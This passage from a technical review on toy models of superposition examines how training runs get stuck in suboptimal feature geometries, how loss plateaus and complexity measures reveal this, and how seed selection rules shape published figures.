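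Other replications give less detail about frequency. Roe and Goldstein (2025), in *alternative models of superposition*, mention that the original five-feature model does not always represent all five features when trained, but do not report how often it fails. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compares pairs of toy models that differ only in their starting weights, with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Pairs with more neurons had more stored features in common, but the two models in a pair arranged those shared features differently across the neurons. In the standard toy model, a rotation alone could cause that mismatch without changing any angle between columns, so comparing neurons doesn't establish that the geometries differ.

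None of these replications fully tabulates how many seeds end in each geometry by optimiser or by the size of the starting weights. The evidence shows that failures are common under some conditions and that the starting weights, step size and optimiser all affect them, but it does not support a general failure rate for the five-feature model. That rate also cannot be inferred from much larger models such as those in *Emergent phases of superposition*, where different seeds gave very similar results.

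### When a different minimum is no worse

Runs can also end in different arrangements with practically the same loss. Neubauer and Assis found two such solutions at their lowest sparsity, 0.426. One was a hexagon with positive biases. In the other, the model used one dimension for a single feature and represented the remaining five in the second dimension. Both had an average squared error a little above 0.15, while some other runs were stuck at about 0.25.

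The idea that training could end in any of several equally good minima had already motivated *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022). A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, so it is easier to interpret than a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated ones. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger investigated whether they could get more monosemantic neurons without making the network worse at its task.

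Jermyn and colleagues' model differs from the standard toy model. A fixed random matrix first compresses 512 sparse features into 64 numbers. The trained network passes these numbers through a layer of neurons with biases and ReLUs, then through a second matrix that reconstructs the original features. Each feature is active with probability 1/64, so an input has eight active features on average. Because the network has its own layer of neurons, the researchers could vary the number of neurons separately from the amount of compression. Most experiments used 1,024 neurons.

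They scored each neuron by activating each feature on its own and dividing the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its score was above 0.999.

Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, greatly changed this count. Low learning rates left many neurons that responded to a large share of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, another five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that came close to the threshold. The more monosemantic solutions did not have higher loss. Jermyn and colleagues describe the final losses as the same, although in one caption they mention slightly lower loss at higher learning rates.

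The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues next started every bias near −1. At first no neuron was active and the gradient was zero, much as it is for a missing feature with a negative bias in the standard toy model. They therefore slowly pulled the biases towards zero until neurons began to activate. They turned this pull off for the second half of training so that the final solutions would be minima of the original loss. Models trained this way became highly monosemantic even at low learning rates.

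The effect of the negative start on loss depended on the number of neurons. Models with the negative start had the same loss as models with the ordinary start at 16 to 128 neurons, slightly higher loss at 256 to 512, and slightly lower loss above 512, which is also the number of features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that monosemantic solutions suit this task when there are enough neurons to give every feature its own.

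In a harder task, where the network had to output the absolute value of each feature, the solutions no longer had equal losses, and the more monosemantic ones had lower loss. Some runs that started with negative biases still ended in mostly polysemantic solutions. A slower pull on the biases helped, perhaps because it gave the network more time to learn while they were still negative.

It is less certain that these solutions are separate local minima. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe they are. If a path of equal loss connected the solutions, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss levels off, and in the main experiment it mostly did not. In some other runs the number kept rising, especially when some features were much rarer than others. The researchers suspect that those networks were still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect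 the total loss. They did not check for a connecting path directly, so the solutions could still belong to one broad, flat region.

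## Training curves: stalled, unfinished and finished runs

Jermyn and colleagues counted monosemantic neurons throughout training. In the standard toy model too, recording the loss, columns and biases during training can sometimes show whether the model has settled or its geometry is about to change.

### Plateaus in the six-feature model

Chen and colleagues trained six-feature models in two dimensions to test whether training slows near the critical points in their catalogue. For one set of runs, they drew 1,000 training examples, each with one active feature, and started each model at a square plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. Each run made 4,500 passes through the data, or 225,000 steps.

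The loss falls in steps, staying level at a value that matches one critical point in the catalogue, then dropping suddenly to the value of another. In one run, the columns and biases went from a square with a dead corner to a full square and then to a pentagon.

Chen and colleagues also trained a larger set of 400 models from more varied starting points. They drew the starting weights from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution that favours parameter settings that fit a dataset well. They based it on only 100 examples, so it was still broad and included many poor solutions. They trained each model on 1,000 examples for 5,000 passes. These runs also spent most of their time on plateaus at the catalogue's loss values.

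The table shows most of the transitions that Chen and colleagues observed across both sets, with losses calculated from the exact formula. A plus sign marks an unused feature with a positive bias, and a minus sign marks a dead corner.

| Transition | Features represented | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4+--- → 4-- | 1 → 2 | 0.271 → 0.222 |
| 4+-- → 4- | 2 → 3 | 0.215 → 0.167 |
| 4+- → 4 | 3 → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 |
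| 4++- → 4+ | 3 → 4 | 0.153 → 0.104 |
| 4+ → 5 | 4 → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 |
| 5 → 5+ | 5 → 5 | 0.069 → 0.062 |

Some runs made several transitions in a row. The longest sequence is 4++- → 4+ → 5 → 5+.

In every row except the last, one plus sign disappears and the model represents one more feature. As the exact results suggest, only features with positive biases fill gaps in the polygon, and the model stops adding features when none of these are left. One of the observed sequences ends at 4--, with two of the six features represented and a loss more than four times the hexagon's.

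The step from 5 to 5+ needs a different explanation, because the missing feature starts with a negative bias. Inside the flat region around the pentagon, that feature's gradient is zero on every example, so noise from small batches cannot move it. The region ends where the leftover column's squared length equals the size of the feature's negative bias. Beyond that edge, the feature's output is positive when the feature is strongly active, and training can then raise the bias. A run that settled near the edge could leave the region after a long time. Chen and colleagues do not say whether this happened.

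Transitions were uncommon in runs that began near a square. An appendix shows seven runs in addition to the main example, which Chen and colleagues describe as all the runs from 30 seeds that had a transition, so about three quarters of the seeds had none.

That fraction does not measure how often a model with ordinary random weights gets stuck. Chen and colleagues chose the noisy square so that training would soon pass through high-loss critical points, which made transitions easier to observe. Their experiments are good evidence about where training can pause and which transitions are possible.

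### Why no run went from the pentagon to the hexagon

None of the observed transitions ends in the hexagon, although its loss is 30% lower than the pentagon's. The hexagon did appear when Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior instead of training. In those experiments, pentagons were the most common shape for datasets of a few hundred examples, and hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples.

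For each dataset size, they drew ten datasets and ran six randomly started Markov chains on each. Each chain moves through parameter space at random and visits each region in proportion to its probability. They classified the samples by counting the corners of the shape and the positive biases.

The number of examples matters because the posterior depends on two properties of a solution: its loss, and how much of the surrounding parameter space has nearly the same loss. For a dataset of n examples, Chen and colleagues approximate the balance with

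F = nL + λ log n + c

where a lower F means more probability, and c is a constant that depends mainly on the size of the weights. The symbol λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss is around a solution. For the pentagon and hexagon it equals half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The model has 12 weights and 6 biases, so 18 parameters. At the hexagon, only rotation leaves the loss unchanged, which gives λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, the leftover feature's column and bias can also vary freely, which removes three more directions and gives λ = 7.

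The pentagon therefore occupies more of the parameter space, and the hexagon has the lower loss. As n grows, the loss term grows faster than the logarithm, and the two values of F become equal at n = 601. (The probability model that Chen and colleagues print includes a factor of one half that this calculation omits. Keeping it would move the crossing to about 1,300, so the sampling code presumably left it out too.)

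Each dataset size had its own chains with random starts, so hexagons could become more common without any chain turning a pentagon into a hexagon. The sampler also moves every parameter at random, including those with no gradient, which SGD does not do.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition to the hexagon may have a low probability at each SGD step. Inside the pentagon's flat region, that probability is zero. From 5+, noise would have to push the model to a higher loss before it could reach the hexagon.

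The training runs used 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon, so a shortage of data does not explain the missing transition either. The runs ended in pentagons because of where they started and how gradient descent moves from there.

### Jumps in larger models

Elhage and colleagues had already seen sudden changes in a model with many equally important features. All its features ended up in antipodal pairs, with a feature dimensionality of 1/2. During training, some features jumped between dimensionalities and swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the next. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI independently reproduced these jumps.

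Elhage and colleagues suspect that smooth-looking loss curves in larger models consist of many small jumps. If so, a feature could still be changing its arrangement while the total loss looks flat, and a plot of feature dimensionalities would show the change more clearly.

Tom McGrath suggested that the jumps might be solutions moving between minima. Chen and colleagues' plateaus suggest that a run may instead stay near a saddle for a long time and then move downhill without crossing a barrier. Telling these explanations apart would require the gradient and curvature just before a jump, which Elhage and colleagues do not report.

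The three-dimensional runs that end in an octahedron also pass through distinct stages. The model first learns a linear solution, equivalent to principal component analysis, and later moves to a better nonlinear one. Each stage corresponds to a separate part of the loss curve and a different change in the geometry of the feature vectors.

In the finished octahedron, opposite corners hold features from different correlated sets. On some routes the intermediate shape is an antiprism, two parallel triangles with one twisted relative to the other. Elhage and colleagues presume that the route depends on which shape the model is closest to when the preceding stage ends. A regular octahedron is itself a triangular antiprism, so an irregular antiprism can become one without any column passing another.

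Stopping these runs early could make them look as if they had reached different solutions, even though further training would bring them to the same one. A snapshot from the linear stage would probably also show correlated features merged, so incomplete training is another possible cause of the merged pairs seen in two dimensions.

### Why a run may be unfinished

Sparse features make gradients noisy. At a density of 0.001, a batch of 1,024 examples contains a given feature about once on average, and 36% of batches do not contain it. When the feature appears, its gradient depends on its value and on which other features are active.

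If the learning rate stays constant, this noise also prevents the weights from settling at a minimum. Each noisy step moves them away and later steps pull them back, so the loss levels off slightly above its lowest value. Near an ordinary minimum, the excess loss under SGD is roughly proportional to the learning rate. The noise may also make the columns look irregular, even though the run has found the right basin.

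Leaving a saddle can also take many steps. In the 4+-- solution in which the two live corners form a single antipodal pair, adding a small column of length r perpendicular to the pair lowers the loss by about 0.097r². With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.005, each step lengthens the column by about 0.1%. If this rate held, the column would take about 4,700 steps to grow from a length of 0.01 to 1. Halfway through, it would be only 0.1 long and the loss would have fallen by less than 0.5%. Starting from a length of 0.001 would add about 2,400 steps.

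These numbers assume that every example contains an active feature. At a density of 0.001, only 0.6% of six-feature examples do, so plain gradient descent with the same learning rate would need more than 100 times as many steps. Adam makes up for much of the difference by scaling each parameter's steps according to its recent gradients. Even so, a step count that works at one sparsity may be much too low at another, as Bal's 1,500-step runs showed.

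### A training recipe for very sparse features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, describe a training schedule that addresses these problems. They trained toy models on 10,000 features at a density of 0.001, with as few as two hidden dimensions. Unlike in the original experiments, they used fixed training sets and rescaled every input to length 1.

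Their recipe has these settings:

- 50,000 updates with AdamW, each computed on the full training set
- a learning rate that rises linearly to 0.001 over the first 2,500 steps
- a cosine decay from 0.001 to zero over the remaining steps
- a weight decay of 0.01, which steadily shrinks the parameters, unless they state otherwise

Henighan and colleagues say that the number of updates, the full batches and the falling learning rate all seem important. Full batches remove the random variation between steps, and the falling rate reduces the remaining movement around the minimum. The large number of updates gives slow changes time to finish. Henighan and colleagues do not explain the warm-up, an initial rise in the learning rate, but it usually prevents large steps while Adam's estimates are based on only a few gradients. They also do not report runs with each ingredient removed separately, so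 their results do not show which one matters most.

Full-batch training requires a finite dataset, and the best solution for that dataset may differ from the best one for the whole input distribution. With small training sets, Henighan and colleagues found that the compressed training examples formed regular polygons while the feature columns looked disordered. A researcher who plotted only the columns could mistake a well-optimised memorising model for a failed run. In a comment published with their paper, Adam Jermyn found that models began to learn the features themselves once each feature appeared about ten times in the data. At a density of 0.001, that requires about 10,000 examples.

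Jermyn also repeated the main experiment, following the published description as closely as he could. He found the same overall pattern, but his models switched to learning features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could find the cause of the difference, which suggests that some setting missing from the published description also matters.

The recipe is unlikely to recover a feature that receives no gradient. Weight decay would shrink such a feature's bias by only about 22% over the whole schedule, for example from −0.30 to about −0.23. The feature's column would shrink as well, so its output would stay at zero. Henighan and colleagues still trained several seeds in some experiments and kept the one with the lowest training loss, to avoid local minima.

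Tom Henighan and Chris Olah later revisited the geometry in larger models. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, they write that training longer "seems to also produce cleaner structure". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) adds that in some regimes, longer training produces clean geometry that would not otherwise exist. Having more features compete for the same dimensions has a similar effect, which Henighan and Olah could not explain. Messy geometry may therefore come from too little training or too few competing features.

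The notes include no step counts or losses for this observation, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Cleaner structure also doesn't necessarily mean lower loss. With six features in the one-active-feature limit, longer training could turn a rough pentagon into a perfect one without bringing it closer to the hexagon.

### What complexity measures can detect

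The local learning coefficient can also be used to follow a run. Chen and colleagues estimated it every 30 passes through the data by taking 500 small random steps from the current weights, with a restoring force that kept the walk close to them. The estimate is higher when the loss rises in many directions, because the loss then increases more on average during the walk.

In Chen and colleagues' runs, the estimated coefficient rose whenever the loss dropped from one plateau to the next. Solutions with lower loss generally had fewer free directions. The estimates were negative at the most degenerate plateaus, although the true coefficient cannot be negative. Chen and colleagues attribute this to using the same sampler settings throughout, and say the estimates are still in the correct order.

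Even an exact coefficient would not always identify a failed run. The pentagon has a coefficient of 7 and the hexagon has 8.5, so a lower value can indicate a leftover feature whose parameters are free to vary. But 5+ also has a coefficient of 8.5, because its unused column and bias are fixed. A model stuck at 5+ is as complex as the hexagon by this measure, although its loss is higher.

Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, report a coefficient that moves in the opposite direction. They used Adam to train one toy model on six features in two dimensions, at a density of 0.001, with each feature 0.85 times as important as the one before it. The main transition came at about step 250. From step 0 to the transition, the loss fell from 0.0013 to 0.00082 and the estimated coefficient from 0.243 to 0.075.

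The tested alternatives to the coefficient, which take less compute, also changed. The smallest singular value of the compressed inputs, which measures their spread along the narrowest direction, rose from 0.30 to 2.39. The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the gradients fell by a factor of about 540.

Chen and colleagues compare plateaus near critical points, whereas Shirodkar and Narayanan start from untrained weights, where the usual interpretation of the coefficient does not apply. The fall in the coefficient therefore does not contradict Chen and colleagues' result. If Shirodkar and Narayanan's loss is summed over features, a model that always outputs zero would have a loss of about 0.0014, so their model had learned almost nothing at step 0. On the same assumption, a square storing the four most important features would have a loss of about 0.0003, so their model still had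 much to learn at step 250.

The scales differ as well. The true coefficient is at least 0.5 at any minimum where the loss rises quadratically in at least one direction, but both values Shirodkar and Narayanan report are lower. Their estimates for other models depend heavily on the sampler settings. For one set of linear networks, estimates between 3.7 and 6.7 fell to between 0.014 and 0.081 under different settings. Their calibration table does not include the toy model, so the sizes of the toy model's two values are hard to interpret.

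This run is still evidence that several measures can detect a structural change as it happens. But it is only one run, and none of the measures indicates whether the model will change again.

### Why a level loss curve is not enough

A flat loss curve may mean that the model has reached a good minimum, or that it is slowly leaving a saddle. In the antipodal-pair example, the loss falls by less than 0.5% over more than 2,000 steps, even though the model is about to represent another feature. Noise between batches could easily hide a decrease this small.

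The learning rate can also flatten the curve by itself. In the schedule that Henighan and colleagues used, the last tenth of the cosine decay covers 4,750 steps but accounts for less than 0.2% of the learning rate summed over the whole decay. The weights can hardly move during those steps, so the loss would probably look level even if the run had not reached a minimum. A plateau that begins while the learning rate is still high, as in *Emergent phases of superposition*, is better evidence that the run has settled, but a saddle or a poor local minimum can also produce such a plateau.

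For six features in the one-active-feature limit, the height of a loss plateau is more informative than its flatness. A square with a loss of 0.104 has a missing feature with a positive bias and may still become a pentagon. In a square with a loss of 0.111, both missing features have negative biases and neither can return. The two losses differ by only about 6%, and most toy models have no catalogue of exact losses to compare with, so one could not tell from the loss curve which kind of square a run had reached.

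## Whether the problem fades in larger models

Most of the stuck runs described so far come from models with two hidden dimensions. If only those models get stuck, the problem has little bearing on models with more hidden dimensions.

### Above three dimensions

In the most direct observation, Henighan and colleagues report that sensitivity to the random seed is "greatly reduced" in models with more than three hidden dimensions. This sensitivity had led them to keep the best of several runs in some experiments. They also trained four models at each combination of width and dataset size, and again found much more consistent results above three dimensions.

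They call the reduced sensitivity a qualitative finding and give no figures for how much the losses differed between seeds at any width. They also saw it only in their own training setup, which used fixed datasets, full batches and weight decay.

Henighan and colleagues' observation avoids the problem with comparing five-feature models in two and three dimensions, which is that the third dimension makes room for every feature. They used 10,000 features, so a model with four dimensions still has to leave out nearly all of them, at least when the dataset is large enough for it to learn features instead of memorising examples.

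### Small shapes in a large space

Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 identical features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They estimated how many features each model had learned by adding up the squared lengths of the columns of its weight matrix, since a learned feature contributes about 1 and an unlearned one about 0. Over a wide range of sparsity, the models used about half a dimension per learned feature, the ratio antipodal pairs would give.

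The dimensionalities of individual features showed more structure. They clustered at a few fractions, and Elhage and colleagues matched each fraction to a shape. If k features share d dimensions equally, each gets d/k:

| Dimensionality | Shape | Features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | pentagon | 5 | 2 |
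| 3/8 | square antiprism (two parallel squares, one twisted) | 8 | 3 |

Each of these shapes fits in three dimensions or fewer, although the models had 30. To explain this, Elhage and colleagues suggest that a model divides its space into small perpendicular subspaces and puts one shape in each. Mathematicians call such a combination a tegum product. A triangular bipyramid, for example, combines a triangle with an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. Its points cluster at 2/3 and 1/2, as expected if the triangle and the pair are separate. If its five features shared three dimensions equally, they would cluster at 3/5.

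Features in different subspaces have a dot product of zero, so they never affect each other's outputs. If the features are independent, the population loss at any sparsity is exactly the sum of the losses of the separate shapes, plus a fixed amount for each unused feature. A 30-dimensional model of this kind is a collection of small toy models, and each could settle in the wrong shape.

However, the parts are not completely isolated during training, since the jumps in dimensionality described earlier show features moving between arrangements. In a five-feature model stuck in a square, one particular feature has to fill the gap, but in a model with 400 identical features, any of several hundred spare ones could fill it, and some may start out pointing in a useful direction. This may be why Tom Henighan and Chris Olah found cleaner structure when more features competed for the same dimensions,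 though they did not test this explanation.

### Points between the clusters

Some features have dimensionalities between the listed fractions, and there are several possible reasons.

Training may be unfinished. Features would be partway between two values in a snapshot taken during a jump. Henighan and Olah found that longer training gives cleaner structure, which suggests that unfinished training accounts for some of the scatter.

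The run may also have ended in a worse local minimum. In the one-active-feature limit, the column for a square's dead corner can shrink from length 1 to 0.5 without changing the loss. Its dimensionality is then 0.2 and the opposite column's is 0.8, neither of which is close to a listed fraction.

But a solution can have the best possible loss and still have dimensionalities outside the clusters. Three unit columns at angles of 110, 120 and 130 degrees to each other have zero loss in the same limit, just like a regular triangle, and their dimensionalities are about 0.73, 0.65 and 0.60.

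Finally, the dimensionality measure can shift. Henighan and colleagues found pentagons whose features had dimensionalities noticeably below 2/5. They attribute this to the other 9,995 features, whose tiny columns together add significantly to the denominator. If a pentagon's columns have length 1.17 and every other column has length 0.01, the expected dimensionality falls from 0.40 to about 0.35.

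A point on a cluster doesn't guarantee success either, because a square with a missing fifth feature has dimensionalities of exactly 1/2 and 0. The combination of shapes in a model is a better sign. The loss is a sum over shapes, so each shape lowers it by a certain amount per dimension. Unless two shapes lower it by exactly the same amount, a model that contains both would have a lower loss if it filled all its dimensions with the better one. Any shape in the table can fill all 30 dimensions, because 30 is divisible by one, two and three. There are also enough features, since even square antiprisms would use only 80 of the 400.

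A trained model that mixes triangles and antipodal pairs is therefore suboptimal, provided that the features are identical and the subspaces are perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues saw points at both 2/3 and 1/2, which suggests that some of their models were such mixtures. The triangular bipyramid is a natural arrangement for five features in three dimensions, but a large model isn't limited to five features for every three dimensions. Near the sparsity where the two shapes are tied, mixing triangles and pairs would increase the loss only slightly.

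### Ten thousand features

*Emergent phases of superposition* studies much larger models, with 10,000 features in the main experiments and up to 65,536 in the appendix. In narrow models, identical features split into a represented group, whose columns have nearly equal length, and a group whose columns are close to zero. As the width increases, more features join the represented group, until every feature has a column of appreciable length. With an average of 50 active features per input, this happens at a width of about 350.

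The number of represented features is estimated as

r = (Σ_i ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴

which equals k when k columns have the same length and the rest are zero. The experiments repeated several settings with ten seeds and used a single seed for most others. At the repeated settings, the standard deviations of the loss and of r/n, the share of features represented, were too small to see in the main plots.

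In a closer look at 50 active features, the spread of r/n was slightly larger at widths below the transition, where identical features compete for places and chance can affect how many get one. Above the transition, r/n is close to 1 in every run and has little room to vary. The relative spread of the loss had no peak near the transition, although statistical mechanics suggests that fluctuations grow near a continuous phase transition.

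All ten seeds used favourable starts, in which every column had length 1 and a random direction, and every bias was zero. No feature therefore began with the short column and large negative bias that usually left features unused in Neubauer and Assis's six-feature runs. The close agreement between seeds shows that this starting procedure is reliable, but these runs didn't test worse starts.

One of the traps from the small models still occurs at this scale. In the trained models, the biases of unrepresented features typically get stuck at negative values, although the best value is slightly positive. This adds only about 0.4% to the loss from an unrepresented feature when 50 of 10,000 features are active on average, compared with about 14% in the six-feature model with one active feature.

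A different comparison gives some evidence that these models are close to the best solution. Forcing all columns to have the same length barely changed the loss at widths where every feature is represented. The directions in this constrained model also nearly reached the smallest possible average squared overlap. But two arrangements with the same average can have different losses, because positive overlaps raise the loss more than negative ones. The trained arrangements had fewer large positive interference values than a normal distribution with the same variance would have, which lowered the loss further.

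### What a fixed point guarantees

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) try to explain why training settles into regular geometries. They start from the observation that trained models use nearly all their capacity, meaning that the feature dimensionalities add up to almost exactly m. They trained models with 1,024 features at 1,600 combinations of width and sparsity, with two seeds each. The totals were close to m throughout, but fell slightly short at high sparsity.

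Ivanov and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the features' dimensionalities add up to exactly m. They prove that no feature's dimensionality can exceed its leverage score, a quantity computed from the matrix F = WWᵀ, and that the leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. If the dimensionalities add up to m, each must therefore equal that feature's leverage score. This is possible only if each column of W lies entirely within one eigenspace of F, a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor without turning them.

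In their example, three features form a triangle in a plane and two form an antipodal pair along a third axis. F stretches the plane by 3/2 and the axis by 2. With unit columns, dimensionality is the reciprocal of the stretching factor, so it is 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair. Elhage and colleagues found the same two values in place of 3/5.

Ivanov and colleagues then argue that arrangements using the full capacity are stable fixed points of training. The argument needs several further assumptions:

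- Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, with no noise from batches.
- All features have the same sparsity.
- The arrangement is symmetric enough that all matrices sharing its symmetry commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Under these assumptions, the eigenspaces stop rotating and features stop moving between them, but the stretching factors can still change. For example, a regular pentagon whose columns are too short meets the condition, but training will lengthen them. It is a fixed point only in that its eigenspaces have stopped moving.

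The argument also does not show that the arrangement is stable, which would require nearby arrangements to return to it. In the one-active-feature limit, a single antipodal pair in two dimensions, with one unused feature that has a small positive bias, meets the condition that stops the eigenspaces from rotating, but it is a saddle. Although this example uses only half the capacity, it shows that the condition alone does not imply stability. In their main text, Ivanov and colleagues more cautiously describe stability under gradient descent as a hypothesis.

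Even a proof that an arrangement is stable would not rule out distant arrangements with lower loss. With five features in two dimensions, the square in which training gets stuck uses the full capacity, as the pentagon does, but its loss is about four times as high. Ivanov and colleagues do not compare the losses of competing geometries, so their theory describes the arrangements that training may settle in without ranking them by loss.

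In narrow models, nearly full capacity is also weak evidence of good training. If 1,024 columns of equal length point in random directions in 16 dimensions, their dimensionalities add up to about 98.6% of the maximum. In 512 dimensions they add up to 67%, so a total near the maximum is much stronger evidence of good training there.

### Same loss, different geometry

Runs of a large model can reach nearly the same loss with different geometries, because each shape has only a small effect on the total. For example, a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions might represent 75 of the features as 15 pentagons. In the one-active-feature limit, replacing one pentagon with two antipodal pairs, which drops a feature, raises the loss by about 0.2%. The same change in a five-feature model multiplies the loss by 4.2. The effect is much smaller in the larger model because the 325 features that were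 already missing account for most of its loss.

Averaging also makes wider models look more reliable, because their loss varies less between seeds even when each part of the model fails just as often. In a hypothetical model made of separate planes with five features each, every plane independently has a 70% chance of becoming a pentagon and otherwise becomes a square with a missing feature. The 70% is made up, but the losses are the exact ones from the catalogue. The standard deviation of the loss between seeds is 75% of its mean with one plane, 19% with 15 planes and 7% with 100. The average loss is about twice the best loss in every case, and with 15 planes fewer than one run in 200 would consist entirely of pentagons.

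Averaging alone probably does not explain what Henighan and colleagues saw, because they noticed the improvement as soon as models had more than three dimensions. A model with four dimensions has only two planes, and the spread in this example is still 53% of the mean. Wider models may really be easier to train, but a smaller spread in loss is not enough to show that.

In the models of *Emergent phases of superposition*, the angles between columns have even less influence on the loss. At a width of 350, columns in random directions have an average squared overlap only about 3.5% above the minimum for 10,000 columns of equal length. Two runs could therefore have completely different angles and almost the same loss. The seed comparison covers the loss and the number of represented features, which would not reveal such a difference. Checking whether the runs also agree in geometry would require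 comparing the overlaps between their columns, allowing for identical features to swap places.

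## Reporting the best of many seeds

Runs of the same model can end in different arrangements, so a figure depends on whether researchers plot the run with the lowest loss, an average of several runs, or the only run they trained. The lowest-loss run is evidence about the best solution, while a single run or an average is evidence about what training tends to produce.

### The published rules

| Experiment | Runs | What the figure shows |
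|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues: phase diagrams | 10 per point | average without the worst run |
| Elhage and colleagues: two-dimensional models | several, number not given | lowest loss |
| Elhage and colleagues: ten features, five hidden neurons | 1,000 per model | lowest loss |
| Elhage and colleagues: 20, 80, 100 or 400 features | not given | no rule given in the text |
| Henighan and colleagues: some experiments | not given | lowest training loss |
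| Henighan and colleagues: test loss by dataset size | 4 per size | average |
| Henighan and colleagues: test loss by width and dataset size | 4 per combination | average |
| *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* | 2 per size | both runs, compared |
| *Emergent phases of superposition* | 10 at several settings, 1 at most others | seed spread at the repeated settings, single runs elsewhere |

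The phase diagrams cover models with one more feature than dimensions, starting with two features in one dimension. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity, and they varied the extra feature's importance between 0.1 and 10. At each point they plotted whether the model ignored that feature, stored it in superposition or gave it its own dimension. To reduce noise, they discarded the worst of the ten models at each point and averaged the rest.

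The 1,000-run experiment uses a variant with a second ReLU, on the hidden layer. Rotating the hidden activations changes what this model computes, so its five neurons are meaningful units. The figures show how ten features of decreasing importance line up with those neurons. Elhage and colleagues found these small models harder to optimise. For each model in the figures, they trained 1,000 and plotted the one with the lowest loss.

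Elhage and colleagues state no rule for selecting the runs in several of their best-known figures, including the one in which the dimensionalities of 400 features cluster at simple fractions. Those figures may show single runs. To illustrate sudden jumps during training, however, they say they chose a model for its geometry, one in which every feature ended up in an antipodal pair. One example is enough to show that such jumps happen, but not how common they are.

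Henighan and colleagues do not list the experiments in which they selected by training loss. Their training sets are finite, so the run with the lowest training loss is the one that best fits its own examples. With a small dataset, that may simply be the run that memorised them best. They averaged four runs for each dataset size for a different reason: some random training sets are easier to memorise than others, and they wanted to make sure their result was not a fluke of one set.

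More recent papers often report several seeds without selecting among them. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* does not mention selecting models by loss. This suits the experiment, which needs models that arrange the same features differently. Nearly all the neurons in one model had a correlation below 0.5 with their best match in the other. A rotation could explain such a mismatch in the standard toy model, but not here, because the ReLU acts on the hidden neurons. However, the paper compares only one pair of models at each size. The error bars on the alignment scores come from five splits of the data, so they do not show how much the scores would change with another pair of seeds.

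*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) uses five seeds at each of 22 sizes, with a fixed training length and archived results. A later replay with the same seeds reproduced every test loss to within rounding error. The replay makes the results easy to check but gives no information about other seeds.

After training, researchers can also choose which results to fit. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which studies how loss falls with width, fits some of its lines only to the linear part of a log-log loss curve. Readers need to know about such choices for the same reason they need to know how seeds were selected.

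### What the number of runs hides

If each run finds the optimum with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Success rate of one run | Best of 4 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 20% | 59% | 89% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
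| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If each run has only a 0.3% chance of finding the optimum, 1,000 runs have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. A picture of the best run looks the same whether one run in 300 reaches that solution or all of them do. Even 1,000 runs would probably miss a solution that only one run in 10,000 reaches, and more seeds won't help if the starting procedure never leads to the optimum.

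Dropping the worst of ten runs has a much weaker effect. If one run in five gets stuck at a higher loss than the rest, two of the ten are stuck on average, and dropping the worst removes at most one. About 12% of the nine remaining runs are still stuck, and 62% of the points in the diagram average over at least one stuck run.

The failure rate could be higher than one in five. In the exact calculation for two features in one dimension without biases, at least half of small random starts end in the confused solution when features are sparse. If half of all runs failed, 44% of the averaged runs would still be stuck after the worst was discarded. The phase diagrams use models with biases, which may make the confused solution easier to avoid, so the 44% only illustrates how few of the stuck runs the rule might remove.

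An average can also differ from the result of every run. If six of the nine runs store the extra feature with a column of length 1 and the other three give it length 0, the average length is 0.67. A reader might conclude that the model represents the feature weakly, although no run does.

The published diagram has a blurry area around the point where its three regions meet. Tom McGrath attributes the blur to the loss surface, whose minimum moves smoothly from one solution towards another as the sparsity changes. Averaging over runs with different outcomes would produce a similar blur. Both may contribute, and plotting the individual runs at those points would show how much each does.

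### How selection can move a phase boundary

The success rate usually varies across a diagram, so a fixed number of runs does not work equally well everywhere. McGrath's calculation suggests that the problem can be worst near a phase boundary, where the best solution may have a much smaller basin of attraction than the competing solution.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that solution A has the lowest loss at densities above 0.10 and solution B below it. At a density of 0.10, only 0.1% of runs reach B, and this share grows tenfold each time the density halves. All other runs end in A. The boundary in the finished diagram then depends on the rule:

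| Rule at each point | Density at which B takes over in the diagram |
|---|---|
| one run | about 0.015 |
| ten runs, worst dropped, rest averaged | about 0.016 |
| best of 10 | about 0.028 |
| best of 1,000 | about 0.10 |

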